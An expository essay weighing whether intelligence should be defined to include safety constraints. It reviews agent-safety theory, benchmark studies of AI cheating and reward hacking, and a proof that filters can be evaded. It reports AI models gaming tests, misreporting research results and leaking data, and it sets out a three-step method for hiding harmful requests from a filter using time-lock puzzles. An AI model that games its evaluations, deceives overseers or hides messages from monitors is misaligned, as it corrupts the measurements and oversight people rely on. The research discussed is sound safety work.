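The first agent has only u₁ and the second has only u₂. Since cl({u₁}) = {u₁} and cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, neither can reach f, so each is safe alone. Together they have cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}, so the pair is unsafe.

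The failure depends on a rule that needs two capabilities at once. If every rule needed only one, each capability of the pair of agents would trace back to a single starting capability, and the agent that had it could have reached the same result alone. The paper acknowledges that the mathematics is not new, since security researchers have studied attacks that combine permissions for decades. It reports that 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks involving several software tools contained a step that needed two or more capabilities together. That figure includes combinations of any kind, most of which may be harmless.

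Checking a particular team is easy if the rules are known. One can pool the agents' capabilities and compute the closure in time proportional to the size of the rule list. One can also list the minimal unsafe sets in advance (unsafe sets that become safe whichever member is removed) and check whether the team contains one. The paper claims that even recognising a minimal unsafe set is coNP-complete, which would mean there is probably no efficient method. This seems to be a mistake, because it is enough to compute the closure of the set and then the closure after removing each member in turn. Listing all the minimal sets can still take extremely long, since there may be exponentially many. None of these checks will find a dangerous combination that is missing from the rules.

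A definition applied to one agent at a time can't rule out the leak, even with a lower tolerance for violations, because each agent working alone has zero risk. The company would have to apply the definition to the whole team or specify which agents may work together. It could instead stop all its agents from reading the records, but then none could do an audit.

"Safe" here means unable to do what is forbidden, regardless of propensity. A single agent that can read the records and send email is therefore unsafe, even if it would never leak anything. Removing a capability can never make an agent less safe, and an agent with no capabilities is always safe. General capability therefore conflicts with safety almost by definition.

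If safety means following rules, a general agent can be safe by choosing not to leak confidential records. But a team of agents can still leak them even if each agent follows its own rules. One agent might be allowed to copy the records to a shared folder, and another might be allowed to email everything in that folder to a supplier.

### Why no program can certify every agent

Even if some agents meet a joint definition, people may be unable to recognise them. Majumdar argues that no program can always tell whether an agent meets the nine axioms. The argument relies on Rice's theorem (1953): if a property depends only on what a program does, and some programs have it and others don't, then no program can decide for every program whether it has that property.

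"Never deletes an audit record" is a property of this kind. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) points out that "has at most 100 states" is not, because it concerns the program's description, and a checker can count the states.

One can prove the theorem for the audit records using the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program eventually stops. For any program P, one can write an agent that runs P internally and then deletes the records if P stops. The agent is safe exactly when P runs forever. A perfect safety checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

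*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upward and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. A test of a million steps finds nothing wrong with it, but certifying it would require proving the conjecture.

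The same argument applies to capability. If the agent frees disk space only after P stops, a perfect capability checker would solve the halting problem too, so measuring capability and safety separately doesn't avoid the difficulty.

Majumdar's proof has a gap, because the definition covers only agents that stay within fixed limits on time and memory, while Rice's theorem concerns all programs, including those that run forever. Suppose there are finitely many tasks with known probabilities, and every run ends within a fixed number of steps. A checker could then run the agent on every task, follow each possible outcome of its random choices, and calculate exactly whether the agent meets the axioms. The proof would need a further argument to cover agents with such limits.

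Limiting how long programs may run makes perfect checking possible but often impractical. Pérez-Acle proves that if programs may run for T steps, any checker that is always right must take about T steps on some of them. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. A checker that answers before the time limit is wrong about this program.

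Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about fixed-size neural networks in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. If the input has L bits, one can check all 2^L possible values, but a 100-bit input already has more than 10^30.

### Certifiers that may answer "unknown"

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is right about every agent, but people can still prove things about particular agents. Melo and colleagues recommend starting with components that have the desired property and combining them only by operations that provably preserve it. This yields infinitely many agents that provably have the property. The condition on operations is essential because combining safe parts doesn't always preserve safety, as the two agents with the audit records show.

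They also describe a filter that checks each output and replaces an unacceptable one with a harmless default. The filter works for any model that always finishes, as long as someone can specify which outputs are acceptable. They consider specifying this the main practical difficulty.

A checker can also return "unknown" when it finds no proof either way. For example, it could certify any agent that has no means of deleting files and leave the rest undecided. The Linux operating system uses this type of checker for eBPF programs, small programs that run inside its core, and admits only those it can prove safe. Another method, proof-carrying code, requires the supplier of a program to include a proof of its safety.

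A checker that never certifies an unsafe agent will always miss some safe ones. Pérez-Acle constructs a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. A reliable checker can't issue that certificate, so the program searches forever and is safe. The program is only slightly longer than the checker, so the safe programs it misses don't have to be enormous.

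Such cases seem to be rare among programs not designed to defeat a checker. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs and found that about 1.6% were unsafe. Running each program for 128 steps exposed every unsafe one, excluding those whose status the simulation couldn't establish. But random programs are a poor guide to trained agents, and an agent that understood how its checker worked might deliberately delay a violation.

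The wording of a rule also affects what anyone can confirm. If a rule forbids deleting records, a finite log can prove that an agent broke it, but not that the agent never will. If a rule requires the agent to eventually answer every request, a finite log can prove neither compliance nor violation. But if a rule requires the agent to make a backup before its first change to the files, a log can prove compliance, and nothing the agent does later can undo this. Pérez-Acle therefore advises people who need proof of compliance to require an observable action.

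Majumdar concludes that plans for AI to improve itself are ill-posed if they rely on an agent certifying that its successors are AGI. That conclusion is too strong if the agent may reject successors it can't certify. It could build only the successors it has proved to be AGI, though it might have to pass over some better ones.

### Which conflicts remain under weaker demands

The results of Panigrahy and Sharan and of Majumdar both follow from demanding perfection. The first conflict disappears if a capable system is allowed to miss some problems that humans can solve, and the second disappears if a checker is allowed to answer "unknown". An agent does not have to break a rule to be capable in either case.

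The result about combined agents concerns safety itself. It requires only two narrow agents that each do one simple job perfectly. Accepting less capable agents wouldn't remove the problem unless they lost one of the capabilities that combine to cause the harm.

The theorem of Cohen and colleagues belongs partly in each group. The agent is certain to be destroyed or incapacitated only because it must become optimal in every computable environment, and Mentee shows that an agent can learn a great deal under a weaker guarantee. But an agent that doesn't know whether an irreversible action is harmful can't safely find out by trying it, however modest its goals are. It has to learn this some other way, such as from a simulation, a mentor or a rule written by someone who already knows.

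## What capability scores show when rule-breaking counts as success

In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tried to measure how long and difficult a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. The model cheated so often that its score depended mainly on how METR counted the runs in which it cheated. By one method, it could do tasks that take a person about 11 hours, and by another, tasks that take more than 270 hours.

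### Three estimates for one model

METR's measure, the 50% time horizon, is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Task length means the time a person would need, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes. METR tests each model on over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, and models generally succeed less often on the longer ones.

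METR counts two things as cheating: exploiting bugs in the test environment to get a better result, and using strategies that the task disallows. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers. METR detected more cheating than it had for any other public model tested with the same software. It made three estimates:

| What METR did with cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
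|---|---|---|
| Counted them as failures | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

To see how the estimates can differ so much, suppose a model tries ten long tasks. It solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails the other two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if cheating counts as success. If the testers discard the five cheating attempts, the rate is three out of five, or 60%. Tasks of this length are beyond the model's 50% horizon only if cheating counts as failure.

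METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. One estimate is highly uncertain because discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several informative long tasks. The highest estimate far exceeds the length of the longest task in the test. METR concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of the best existing ones, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

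METR usually counts cheating as failure, which builds a constraint into its capability measure, as a count of clean successes does. The score therefore depends partly on the model's propensity to cheat. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so 11.3 hours may be too low. If OpenAI trained the model to cheat less, the horizon could rise without any gain in ability, because the model would honestly solve some tasks it used to cheat on. Discarding the cheating attempts instead can bias the estimate upward if the model cheats mostly on tasks it can't solve. METR also believes that prompts and the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so they could change the horizon too.

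### Cheating and harmful success

METR's definition covers two faults that affect a score differently. Suppose the agent in the disk job alters the program that reports free space. It gets credit for the task even though the disk is as full as before. This is cheating in the narrow sense, and it makes the score wrong on any view of capability.

The agent that deletes the audit records does free the space, but by forbidden means, so this is a harmful success. Whether its score is too high depends on whether keeping the records counts as part of the job.

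What an agent did wrong can depend on the purpose of the test. Suppose a test asks an agent to factor a large number without using code, and the agent uses code anyway and gets the right factors. The score is invalid if the test is meant to measure mental arithmetic. But if someone just needs the factors, the agent has produced them, though it broke a rule to do so.

A score can also be invalid when nobody has broken a rule. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a speed test that used the same inputs for an untimed warm-up and for the timed run. An agent's program saved its answers during the warm-up and looked them up during the timed run. Saving answers is ordinary programming practice, but the score no longer measured how fast the program could calculate them. In another test, the scoring software gave full marks to an empty submission. Enforcing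 rules of conduct would therefore not make every capability score valid.

### How often agents cheat

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BaitBench*, tested whether agents would take shortcuts they could have ignored. They gave seven agents machine-learning tasks in which the agents had to predict a value for each row of a table. Each task had a public test with a planted shortcut and a hidden test without it. In one task, every row came from an entity such as a device, and the value to predict was

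y = βᵀx + b_e + noise

Here x is the list of measurements in the row, and βᵀx is the part of the answer that an agent can learn from them. The offset b_e is fixed for each device e and is unrelated to the measurements. The public test used the same devices as the training data, so an agent could look up each device's offset. The hidden test used new devices, so an agent could not look up their offsets.

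Two language models judged whether the agent in each run had engaged in reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing what the score was meant to measure. In 57.1% of their verdicts, they judged that it had. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, 20.8%. Kimi's rate is low partly because it recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs. In its other runs, the rate was 46.8%.

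The shortcuts didn't work on new data. In the two tasks that asked for a number, the median rise in prediction error between the public and hidden tests was about 1.0 for runs judged to be reward hacking and 0.01 for the rest. The difference in error is real, but it doesn't independently confirm the verdicts, because the judges could see the hidden results.

The public score isn't a good measure of how well these agents can predict new cases, even in the half of the runs where the instructions asked only for the best public score and one could defend the agents for pursuing it. That defense doesn't apply to the other half, in which the instructions warned against such shortcuts. The warning reduced the rate of reward hacking by only 6.2 percentage points, from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4's rate fell by 24.4 points, which accounted for much of the change, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by 8.3. Ignorance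 of the problem can't explain most of the cases, because six of the seven agents showed awareness of it in at least 88% of the runs that both judges had called reward hacking.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents on a wider range of work. Most of its tasks make clear that the agent should work honestly, but also contain a clue to a way of cheating. In one, an interviewer wants to assess the agent's writing, and log files reveal where another candidate's story is stored. The agent counts as cheating if it opens the story, but not if it only finds the clue.

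Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest average cheating rate across ten categories of work, 11.2%, and Grok 4.7 had the highest, 77.9%. One category is scored by how far an agent shifts its estimates toward the user's opinion, so the average isn't purely a share of runs. The average also hides large differences between categories for the same agent. GPT-6 Sol cheated in every run of several categories but never in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in every run of office work but in only 2% of board games.

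Explicit reminders worked much better here than in BaitBench, at least for some agents. Adding "Don't cheat!" to the prompt cut GPT-6 Astra's average from 47.4% to 2.8% and Claude Fable 5.1's from 46.0% to 13.1%. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell only from 74.9% to 58.9%. Much of Astra's cheating seems to have happened because nobody had explicitly ruled it out. An agent may likewise ignore a standing rule unless the prompt repeats it.

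The software around a model also affects how often it cheats. Muse Spark 1.3's average cheating rate, excluding the category on users' opinions, rose from 41.6% to 96.6% when Phan and colleagues replaced the developer's own agent software with a general-purpose version. A cheating rate therefore describes a model together with its prompt and software. It also includes failed attempts, so it doesn't show how much cheating would raise a capability score.

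More capable agents may have more opportunities to cheat. On matched tasks, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted clues than three newer models and made less use of the clues they found. Two older models are not enough to establish a trend, but if the pattern holds, a test that gave valid scores for one generation of agents could give inflated scores for the next.

### How much cheating raises a score

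Shao and colleagues measure the inflation with what they call the Mislead gap:

G = S_exploit − S_intended

S_exploit is the score an agent gets with the shortcut, and S_intended is its score on the same task without it. In five cases that allowed a comparison, the gap, G, ranged from about 0.45 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. The empty submission that earned full marks had a gap of 1.00.

The smallest gap comes from Frontier Science, a set of research questions based on published papers. Agents were supposed to work out the answers, but many found the source paper and copied from it. Answers that closely matched the paper averaged 0.850 and the rest averaged 0.403, a gap of 0.447.

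These five cases show that the inflation can be large, but they aren't a random sample. Shao and colleagues also audited 2,385 records of agents working on 15 benchmarks. They found misleading scores in 67.0% of the records from Frontier Science and 66.7% of those from AutoLab, a test of research and optimisation tasks. The share was at most 21.7% in every other set of records, and zero in five of them. Some sets contained only records that already looked suspicious, so the rates for whole benchmarks could be lower. The problem seems to depend heavily on how a test is built, and Shao and colleagues propose changes to the tests, such as keeping answers out of the agents' reach and checking submissions before scoring them.

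None of METR's three estimates measures S_intended for the tasks on which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. Measuring it would require closing the loopholes and rerunning those tasks. Similarly, the company could write-protect the audit records to see whether the agent that deleted them can free space another way.

### Successes that break a rule

In all these cases, the agents got credit for work they hadn't done. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) measures how often agents do the work but break a rule. It tested three agents on 375 office tasks in web applications, with 3,057 rules attached in total. For example, an agent might have to ask for confirmation before deleting a customer record. The company's rules take priority over the user's preferences, which take priority over the instructions for the task.

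The main metric, Completion under Policy, counts a task only if the agent completes it without breaking any rule. On average, the agents completed 24.3% of tasks but only 15.0% without breaking a rule, so about 38% of their completed tasks involved a violation.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Completed with no violation | Clean share of completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentWorkflowMemory | 34% | 20% | 59% |
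| WorkArena Legacy | 26% | 15% | 58% |
| WebVoyager | 12.8% | 10.3% | 80% |

WebVoyager had the highest clean share but was the least capable. Levy and colleagues explain that it seldom got far enough into a task for the rules to matter, so its clean record is weak evidence that a more capable version would follow them.

Completion under Policy fell from 18.2% on tasks with one rule to 7.1% on tasks with five or more, while the plain completion rate hardly changed. Each additional rule is another chance to fail, so some decline is to be expected. If an agent followed each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would follow all the rules 77% of the time when there were five and 36% of the time when there were twenty. A company with many standing rules would need agents that follow each one very reliably.

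All three agents used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so these levels are weak evidence about current agents. Newer models still complete some tasks unsafely, as GPT-5.5 did in Zhan and colleagues' tests in simulated homes. Such acts may be much rarer in ordinary use than in tests designed to provoke them. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about one in 400 coding tasks taken from OpenAI's employees. Examples included uploading sensitive data to unapproved services and making up research results.

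*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested sixteen systems on 555 customer-service and business tasks. A system passes a task only if it meets every requirement, which can include taking the right actions in the right order, giving a correct reply and leaving protected records alone. The requirements for 165 of the tasks include at least one prohibition. The systems respected all the prohibitions in 91.2% of their attempts at these tasks, but met every requirement in only 66.8%. Nearly three quarters of the failures involved no forbidden act. In these cases, the system had usually failed to do something it was required to do.

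A test of aircraft emergencies gave a similar result. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had twelve models operate the controls of two light aircraft in simulated emergencies, with tasks such as restarting an engine in flight. A run succeeded only if the model reached every goal without breaking any safety constraint from the pilot's handbook. Of 2,628 runs, 1,024 succeeded. Only 20 more reached every goal but broke a constraint, so counting them as successes would raise the success rate from 39.0% to 39.7%.

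The safety condition made so little difference because 276 of the 296 unsafe runs also failed to complete the task. Deleting audit records makes the disk job easier, but in these emergencies, models that took a forbidden action rarely completed the procedure. The models also did not have the text of the handbook's emergency procedures, so many violations may have come from not knowing the right procedure, which is a lack of capability. A model that knew the procedures better might be both safer and more successful.

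The effect was far larger in *RT-SAFE* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026), which had eight models steer a simulated robot through city streets. The models reached their destination in 94.4% of runs, but did so without a collision, hazard or traffic violation in only 0.7%.

Slow thinking explains only part of this gap. Xu and colleagues compared a version in which the world stood still while the model decided what to do with one in which pedestrians and vehicles kept moving. In the hardest setting, the models reached their destination in 91.3% of runs when the world stood still, but did so safely in only 19.8%. When the world kept moving, safe arrivals fell to 0.7% and the average number of collisions per run rose from 3.3 to 40.7. About 84% of the collisions in the moving world happened while the model was still deciding, and giving the models more time to reason raised the average to 62.0. If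 a pedestrian walks into a robot that is standing still, the model hasn't taken a forbidden action, but it still fails a condition that no collision may ever occur. A low rate of safe success can therefore reflect slow decisions as well as a tendency to break rules.

### When rankings change

If counting rule-breaking as failure lowers every agent's score but doesn't change their ranking, a company that only wants the best available agent can use either score. It needs the stricter score to decide whether that agent is good enough. If the ranking changes, the company might choose the wrong agent by using the looser score.

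An agent's rate of clean success is F × q, where F is the share of tasks it completes and q is the share of those completions that involve no violation. Suppose agent 1 completes more tasks than agent 2. Agent 2 overtakes it on clean successes if

q₂ / q₁ > F₁ / F₂

that is, if agent 2's advantage in keeping rules is proportionally larger than agent 1's advantage in completing tasks. In Levy and colleagues' test, AgentWorkflowMemory completed about 2.7 times as many tasks as WebVoyager, while WebVoyager's clean share was only about 1.4 times as high. The order of the three agents therefore stayed the same.

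Counting safety is more likely to change the ranking when agents complete almost every task. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* compares 23 models on 1,044 difficult DESPITE tasks, in which a model has to plan a robot's actions and work out for itself which ones are dangerous. Gemini 3 Pro Preview produced workable plans for the most tasks, 99.6%, but its plans were also safe for only about 71% of tasks. GPT-5 produced workable plans for 99.5% and safe ones for about 81%, so it overtook Gemini once safety counted. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp-Thinking produced workable plans for 99.3% but safe ones for only about 56%.

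The ranking of the 18 open models in that study depended mostly on planning. The share of their plans that worked ranged from 0.4% to 99.3%, while the share that avoided danger, whether or not the plan worked, ranged only from 38% to 57%. Larger models produced more safe plans mainly because more of their plans worked. This suggests that rule-keeping will matter more for rankings as agents approach perfect scores on a test, although a harder test would spread out their capability scores again.

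Dropping the prohibitions in Banerjee and colleagues' test could change the order of the leading systems but not the broader ranking. They give each failure one main cause, and broken prohibitions account for 4 to 15 of each system's failures. Dropping the prohibitions would therefore add at most 15 successes to any system's total. Some of the top eight systems might change places, since they are only 16 successes apart. Nemotron Super 3 120B, which ranked 14th with 364 successes, would still be behind the system in 13th place, which had 422.

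Nemotron Super was also the most compliant of the sixteen. It respected every prohibition in 95.2% of the tasks that had one, compared with 92.1% for the overall leader, Gemini 3.8 Flash. The difference is small, 157 tasks against 152, and comes from a single run of each system. Nemotron Super also made the fewest tool calls per task, so it may have avoided some forbidden actions by doing less. Still, the result shows that a company can't infer an agent's compliance from its overall rank, or its rank from its compliance.

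In the aircraft test, GPT-5.6 Sol had 29 more successes than the runner-up, so it would have come first even if all 20 unsafe completions had belonged to another model. Only models with nearly equal scores could have changed places. In the street test, about six of 864 runs were safe, which is too few to rank eight models by safe success. Xu and colleagues could still rank them by collisions, but the order depended on whether the world kept moving. Inkling had the fewest collisions when the world stood still, and Claude Fable had the fewest when it moved. Grok went from relatively few collisions to the most.

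Cheating can also change rankings. When cheating counts as failure, GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon is roughly the same as Claude Opus 4.6's and shorter than Claude Mythos's, according to Transformer. When cheating counts as success, its time horizon is 270 hours, which would appear to put it far ahead of Opus 4.6, though a fair comparison would have to count the other models' cheating as success too. If agents cheat about equally often, their ranking may stay the same. On Frontier Science, Shao and colleagues judged the score misleading in 65.0% of GPT-5.5's passing runs and 69.7% of Kimi K2.6's, a difference that could be due to chance. But average cheating rates ranged from 11% to 78% in Phan and colleagues' tests, so it isn't safe to assume that cheating inflates all agents' scores equally.

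A company could instead rank agents by a separate safety score, but the result would depend on which safety test it used. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran three safety tests on the same 18 models from 2024 and 2025 and got three different rankings. Llama-3.1-8B had the best score on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent carries out. But on R-Judge, where models judge records of other agents' behaviour, it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless, the lowest share of any model. AgentHarm's score doesn't distinguish refusing a harmful task from failing at it, so a weak agent can look safe because it is incompetent.

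The way a test turns answers into a score matters too. R-Judge's main score, called F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, π is 0.527, so this program scores 0.690. Five of the 21 models that gave valid answers scored lower, although all five could tell safe and unsafe records apart to some extent.

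Small samples can also suggest a conflict between different kinds of safety. Among seven models, Wang and colleagues found that those better at recognising harmless records on R-Judge tended to do worse on AgentHarm, with a rank correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. After adjusting for the models' general knowledge, they also found no link between any safety score and success on customer-service tasks, but with about 20 models they could have missed a moderate one.

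## Arguments for including constraints in the definition

A company can choose an agent by counting the tasks it completes without violating constraints, and it doesn't need to define intelligence to do this. Including constraints in the definition of intelligence needs a further reason. The four arguments for doing so are based on what people mean by a task, what developers have an incentive to build, whether anyone can enforce limits from outside, and what AI is for.

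### The argument from tasks

1. An agent solves a task only if it does what the person who set the task meant.
2. People mean more than they say, including limits on how to do the task.
3. An agent that breaks one of these limits therefore hasn't solved the task.
4. Intelligence is the ability to solve a wide range of tasks.
5. A definition of intelligence should therefore count such a result as a failure.

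The difficulty of a task often comes from its constraints. Anyone can fill in a sudoku grid by ignoring the rule against repeated digits, and anyone can free disk space by wiping the disk. But a company that asks an agent to free 50 gigabytes by midnight expects to keep its payroll, email and audit records, even if it doesn't mention them. The agent has to work out which files nobody needs, which others it can compress and how long that will take. An agent that wipes the disk gives no evidence that it can do any of this.

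*ADEPTS* (D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues, 2025), a framework from Meta for designing AI agents, includes constraints in its description of carrying out a task. The agent should turn what the user wants into actions while respecting the user's permissions and the designer's constraints. It should also ask about the user's goal and constraints whenever a misunderstanding could change the outcome. An agent that isn't sure whether a company still needs last year's logs should therefore ask before deleting them.

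However, many safety constraints protect people who had no part in setting the task. Suppose the company is under investigation, and a manager tells the agent to free some space, hoping it will delete audit records that the tax authority requires the company to keep. An agent that guesses this and deletes the records has done what the manager meant, so it has solved the task. The argument covers limits that belong to the task, but in this case it favours the agent that breaks the law.

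A supporter can reply that the manager isn't the only one who sets the task. A company hires an accountant to do the accounts lawfully, and a manager's private wishes don't change that job. Agents also work for several parties at once. In Ferreira's theory, an agent may do only what all those parties permit, while D'Oro and colleagues give the designer a say alongside the user.

This reply changes the argument. The second premise was about what people mean, which one can check by asking them, but the reply depends on who has authority over the task. Someone who regards the tax authority's rule as separate from the manager's task hasn't misunderstood the manager. The argument therefore gives a good reason to count the limits that the task-setter has in mind. It extends to limits that protect third parties only for people who already accept that the rule-makers help to set the task.

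### The argument from incentives

1. Developers improve whatever the best-known measures reward.
2. A measure that counts only success rewards breaking a constraint whenever that makes success more likely.
3. Such a measure therefore encourages developers to build agents that break constraints.
4. The best-known measures follow the accepted definition of intelligence.
5. Putting constraints into the definition would therefore encourage developers to build agents that keep them.

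The choice of measure could affect what a developer works on. Agent R, the reckless agent from the ten server jobs, finishes 90% of its jobs, and about 56% of those finished jobs are clean. Suppose its developer has time to raise one of these percentages by ten points. If the measure is the completion rate, raising the clean share adds nothing to the score. If the measure is the rate of clean successes, raising the completion rate adds 0.1 × 0.56 = 0.056, while raising the clean share adds 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the developer would do better to work on rule-keeping.

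Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI-45° Law*, argue that AI capabilities are growing much faster than safety. They complain that developers mostly add protections after building a model and finding its weaknesses. We would expect this pattern if measures of intelligence encouraged developers to neglect safety. But competition for customers could also produce it, so it is weak evidence that the measures are to blame.

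Even if the measures cause the problem, publishing a joint score may fix it without changing the definition. The developer of R has the same incentive whether the leaderboard is labelled "intelligence" or "clean successes". Levy and colleagues, for example, made Completion under Policy their main metric without redefining intelligence.

One can answer that the label "AGI" itself brings rewards. Being first to build AGI would bring a company prestige and investment, and a contract could promise a payment when a system counts as AGI. Under a definition like Majumdar's, the company couldn't claim the label or the payment for an agent that often broke the rules.

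That is a fair point about prizes, but the same definition would have the wrong effect on restrictions. If a law imposed extra controls on AGI, a powerful agent could escape them by breaking too many rules to count as AGI. A joint measure also gives developers a reason to hide violations. If testers catch only two of R's four violations, its rate of clean successes appears to be 0.7 instead of 0.5. Hiding violations would then raise the score as much as preventing them, and the incentive to hide them grows with the prestige of the score.

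### The argument from inseparability

1. A filter can't reliably stop a system that is much more able than the filter.
2. The most intelligent systems will be much more able than anything that checks them.
3. Such a system will therefore stay within its limits only if it has good judgment of its own.
4. If nobody can make an intelligent system safe without giving it judgment, then judgment belongs in the definition of intelligence.

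*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the first premise. The paper considers an untrusted language model that gives harmful answers to some requests. A separate program, the filter, reads each request and either rejects it or passes it to the model. The people who build the filter can test requests on the model, but the filter has no access to the model's internals.

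The filter has to let most innocent requests through, since otherwise it could reject everything. It also has to run much faster than the model. Ball and colleagues think a filter as powerful as the model would make little sense, because people could use it to do the model's work and would still have to make it safe.

Their main theorem is that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent requests, there is a source of harmful requests, about as quick to run, and a model that obeys them, such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful requests from the innocent ones. The theorem assumes that there are time-lock puzzles, which are quick to set but slow to solve, even with many computers working in parallel.

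### How a harmful request gets past the filter

The puzzle that Ball and colleagues use, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed in 1996, consists of repeated squaring. The solver starts with a number r, squares it, divides by n and keeps the remainder, and then does the same to the remainder, t times in all. The answer is

r^(2^t) mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. The number n is the product of two secret primes. As far as anyone knows, a person without the primes has to do all the squarings one after another, but a person who has them can take a shortcut.

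For example, let n = 7 × 11 = 77, r = 2 and t = 10. The ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the answer is 16. Someone who knows the primes can work out that (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. Dividing 2^10 = 1,024 by 60 leaves a remainder of 4, so the answer is 2^4 = 16. In a real puzzle, n is too large to factor and t can be as large as the setter likes.

An attacker can use such a puzzle to hide a harmful request in three steps:

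1. The attacker encrypts the request, using the answer to the puzzle as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits.
2. The attacker uses an ordinary language model to write an innocent-looking request. Language models choose their words partly at random, and the attacker supplies the disguised bits in place of the random ones.
3. The target model works backward from the words to the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the harmful request and carries it out.

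The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it sees a request like any other.

Ball and colleagues prove related results for stronger filters. If the attacker and the model share a secret key, no filter that runs in polynomial time (the usual theoretical standard for an efficient program) can pick out the harmful requests. The proof needs only the weaker assumption that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. A similar result holds if the model publishes a key that anyone can use to send it encrypted messages. Filters that rewrite requests can also fail if the hidden message survives the rewriting.

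Checking the model's answers doesn't always help either. For any model, Ball and colleagues construct a second model and a standard of harm. The second model's answers are harmful by that standard, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's answers, even one that runs longer than the model. The harm depends on a message locked in a puzzle that takes too long to solve. Ball and colleagues interpret this as harm that becomes apparent only when someone acts on the answer.

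### Whether the theorem is about definitions or design

The theorems show only that some models can defeat every filter of a certain kind. Ball and colleagues accept that the models they construct are contrived. But they argue that weaknesses that seemed artificial to cryptographers have often led to real attacks, such as the 2016 theft of over $60 million from programs on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network.

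How much this matters to the company depends on the rule. If the rule is never to delete the audit records, a hidden message doesn't help the agent, because it still has to issue a delete command, which write protection will block. Ball and colleagues note that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. But if the rule is never to leak the records, an agent with access to email could encrypt them and hide them in a friendly message to a supplier, and a filter on outgoing mail might be unable to detect them. The company could cut off the agent's email, but the agent would then be less useful.

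Ball and colleagues conclude that an aligned system's intelligence "cannot be separated from its judgment". As a claim about design, this gives developers a good reason not to rely on filters alone when harm is hard to recognise. It doesn't show that judgment inside the model would work, since their theorems cover only external checks.

The theorem doesn't establish that intelligence includes judgment by definition, and its proof is evidence against that claim. The rigged model answers every request that contains no hidden message exactly as the original model does. The two would therefore get the same scores on ordinary tests, but the rigged model would also obey hidden requests to do harm. This means a system can have intelligence without judgment, even though a filter can't make up for the lack.

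One could still defend the fourth premise on the grounds that judgment takes ability. If a filter can't recognise harm because it has too little computing power, then recognising harm is a demanding mental task, and a general measure of intelligence should cover it. This argument is persuasive, but it justifies including only the ability to tell what is forbidden. A test of that ability would be another test of capability, like the questions about everyday morality that Hendrycks and colleagues include.

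Ball and colleagues also use their results to argue against the "Scientist AI" that Yoshua Bengio and others proposed in 2025. This system would explain the world without pursuing goals, and could serve as a guard that checks what agents do. Bengio and colleagues accept that such a guard must be as intelligent as the system it oversees. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would then use the untrusted system at all. One answer is that the guard doesn't act, so a company that wants its disks cleaned still needs an agent.

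### The argument from purpose

1. People build AI systems to get what people want.
2. A machine that is good at achieving its own objectives can give people something they don't want, and the better it is, the more harm it can do.
3. The field should therefore aim to build machines that achieve people's objectives.
4. A field should define its central term by what it aims to build.
5. The definition of intelligence should therefore include serving people's objectives, along with the limits people set.

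The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues for the first three steps in *Human Compatible* (2019). On the traditional view, machines are intelligent to the extent that we can expect their actions to achieve their objectives. Legg and Hutter's measure fits this description. Russell proposes that the field aim instead for beneficial machines, whose actions we can expect to achieve *our* objectives. Such a machine would be unsure what people want and would learn about it from their behavior.

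The uncertainty gives the machine a reason to accept correction. Suppose the disk agent is considering whether to delete an old folder. It estimates a 70% chance that deletion would be worth 10 to the company and a 30% chance that it would be worth −20. Deleting the folder at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If the agent lets the company stop it, and the company knows what it needs, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so accepting correction is better for the agent's own purpose. But if the agent were certain that the company didn't need the folder, it would gain nothing by waiting for an objection.

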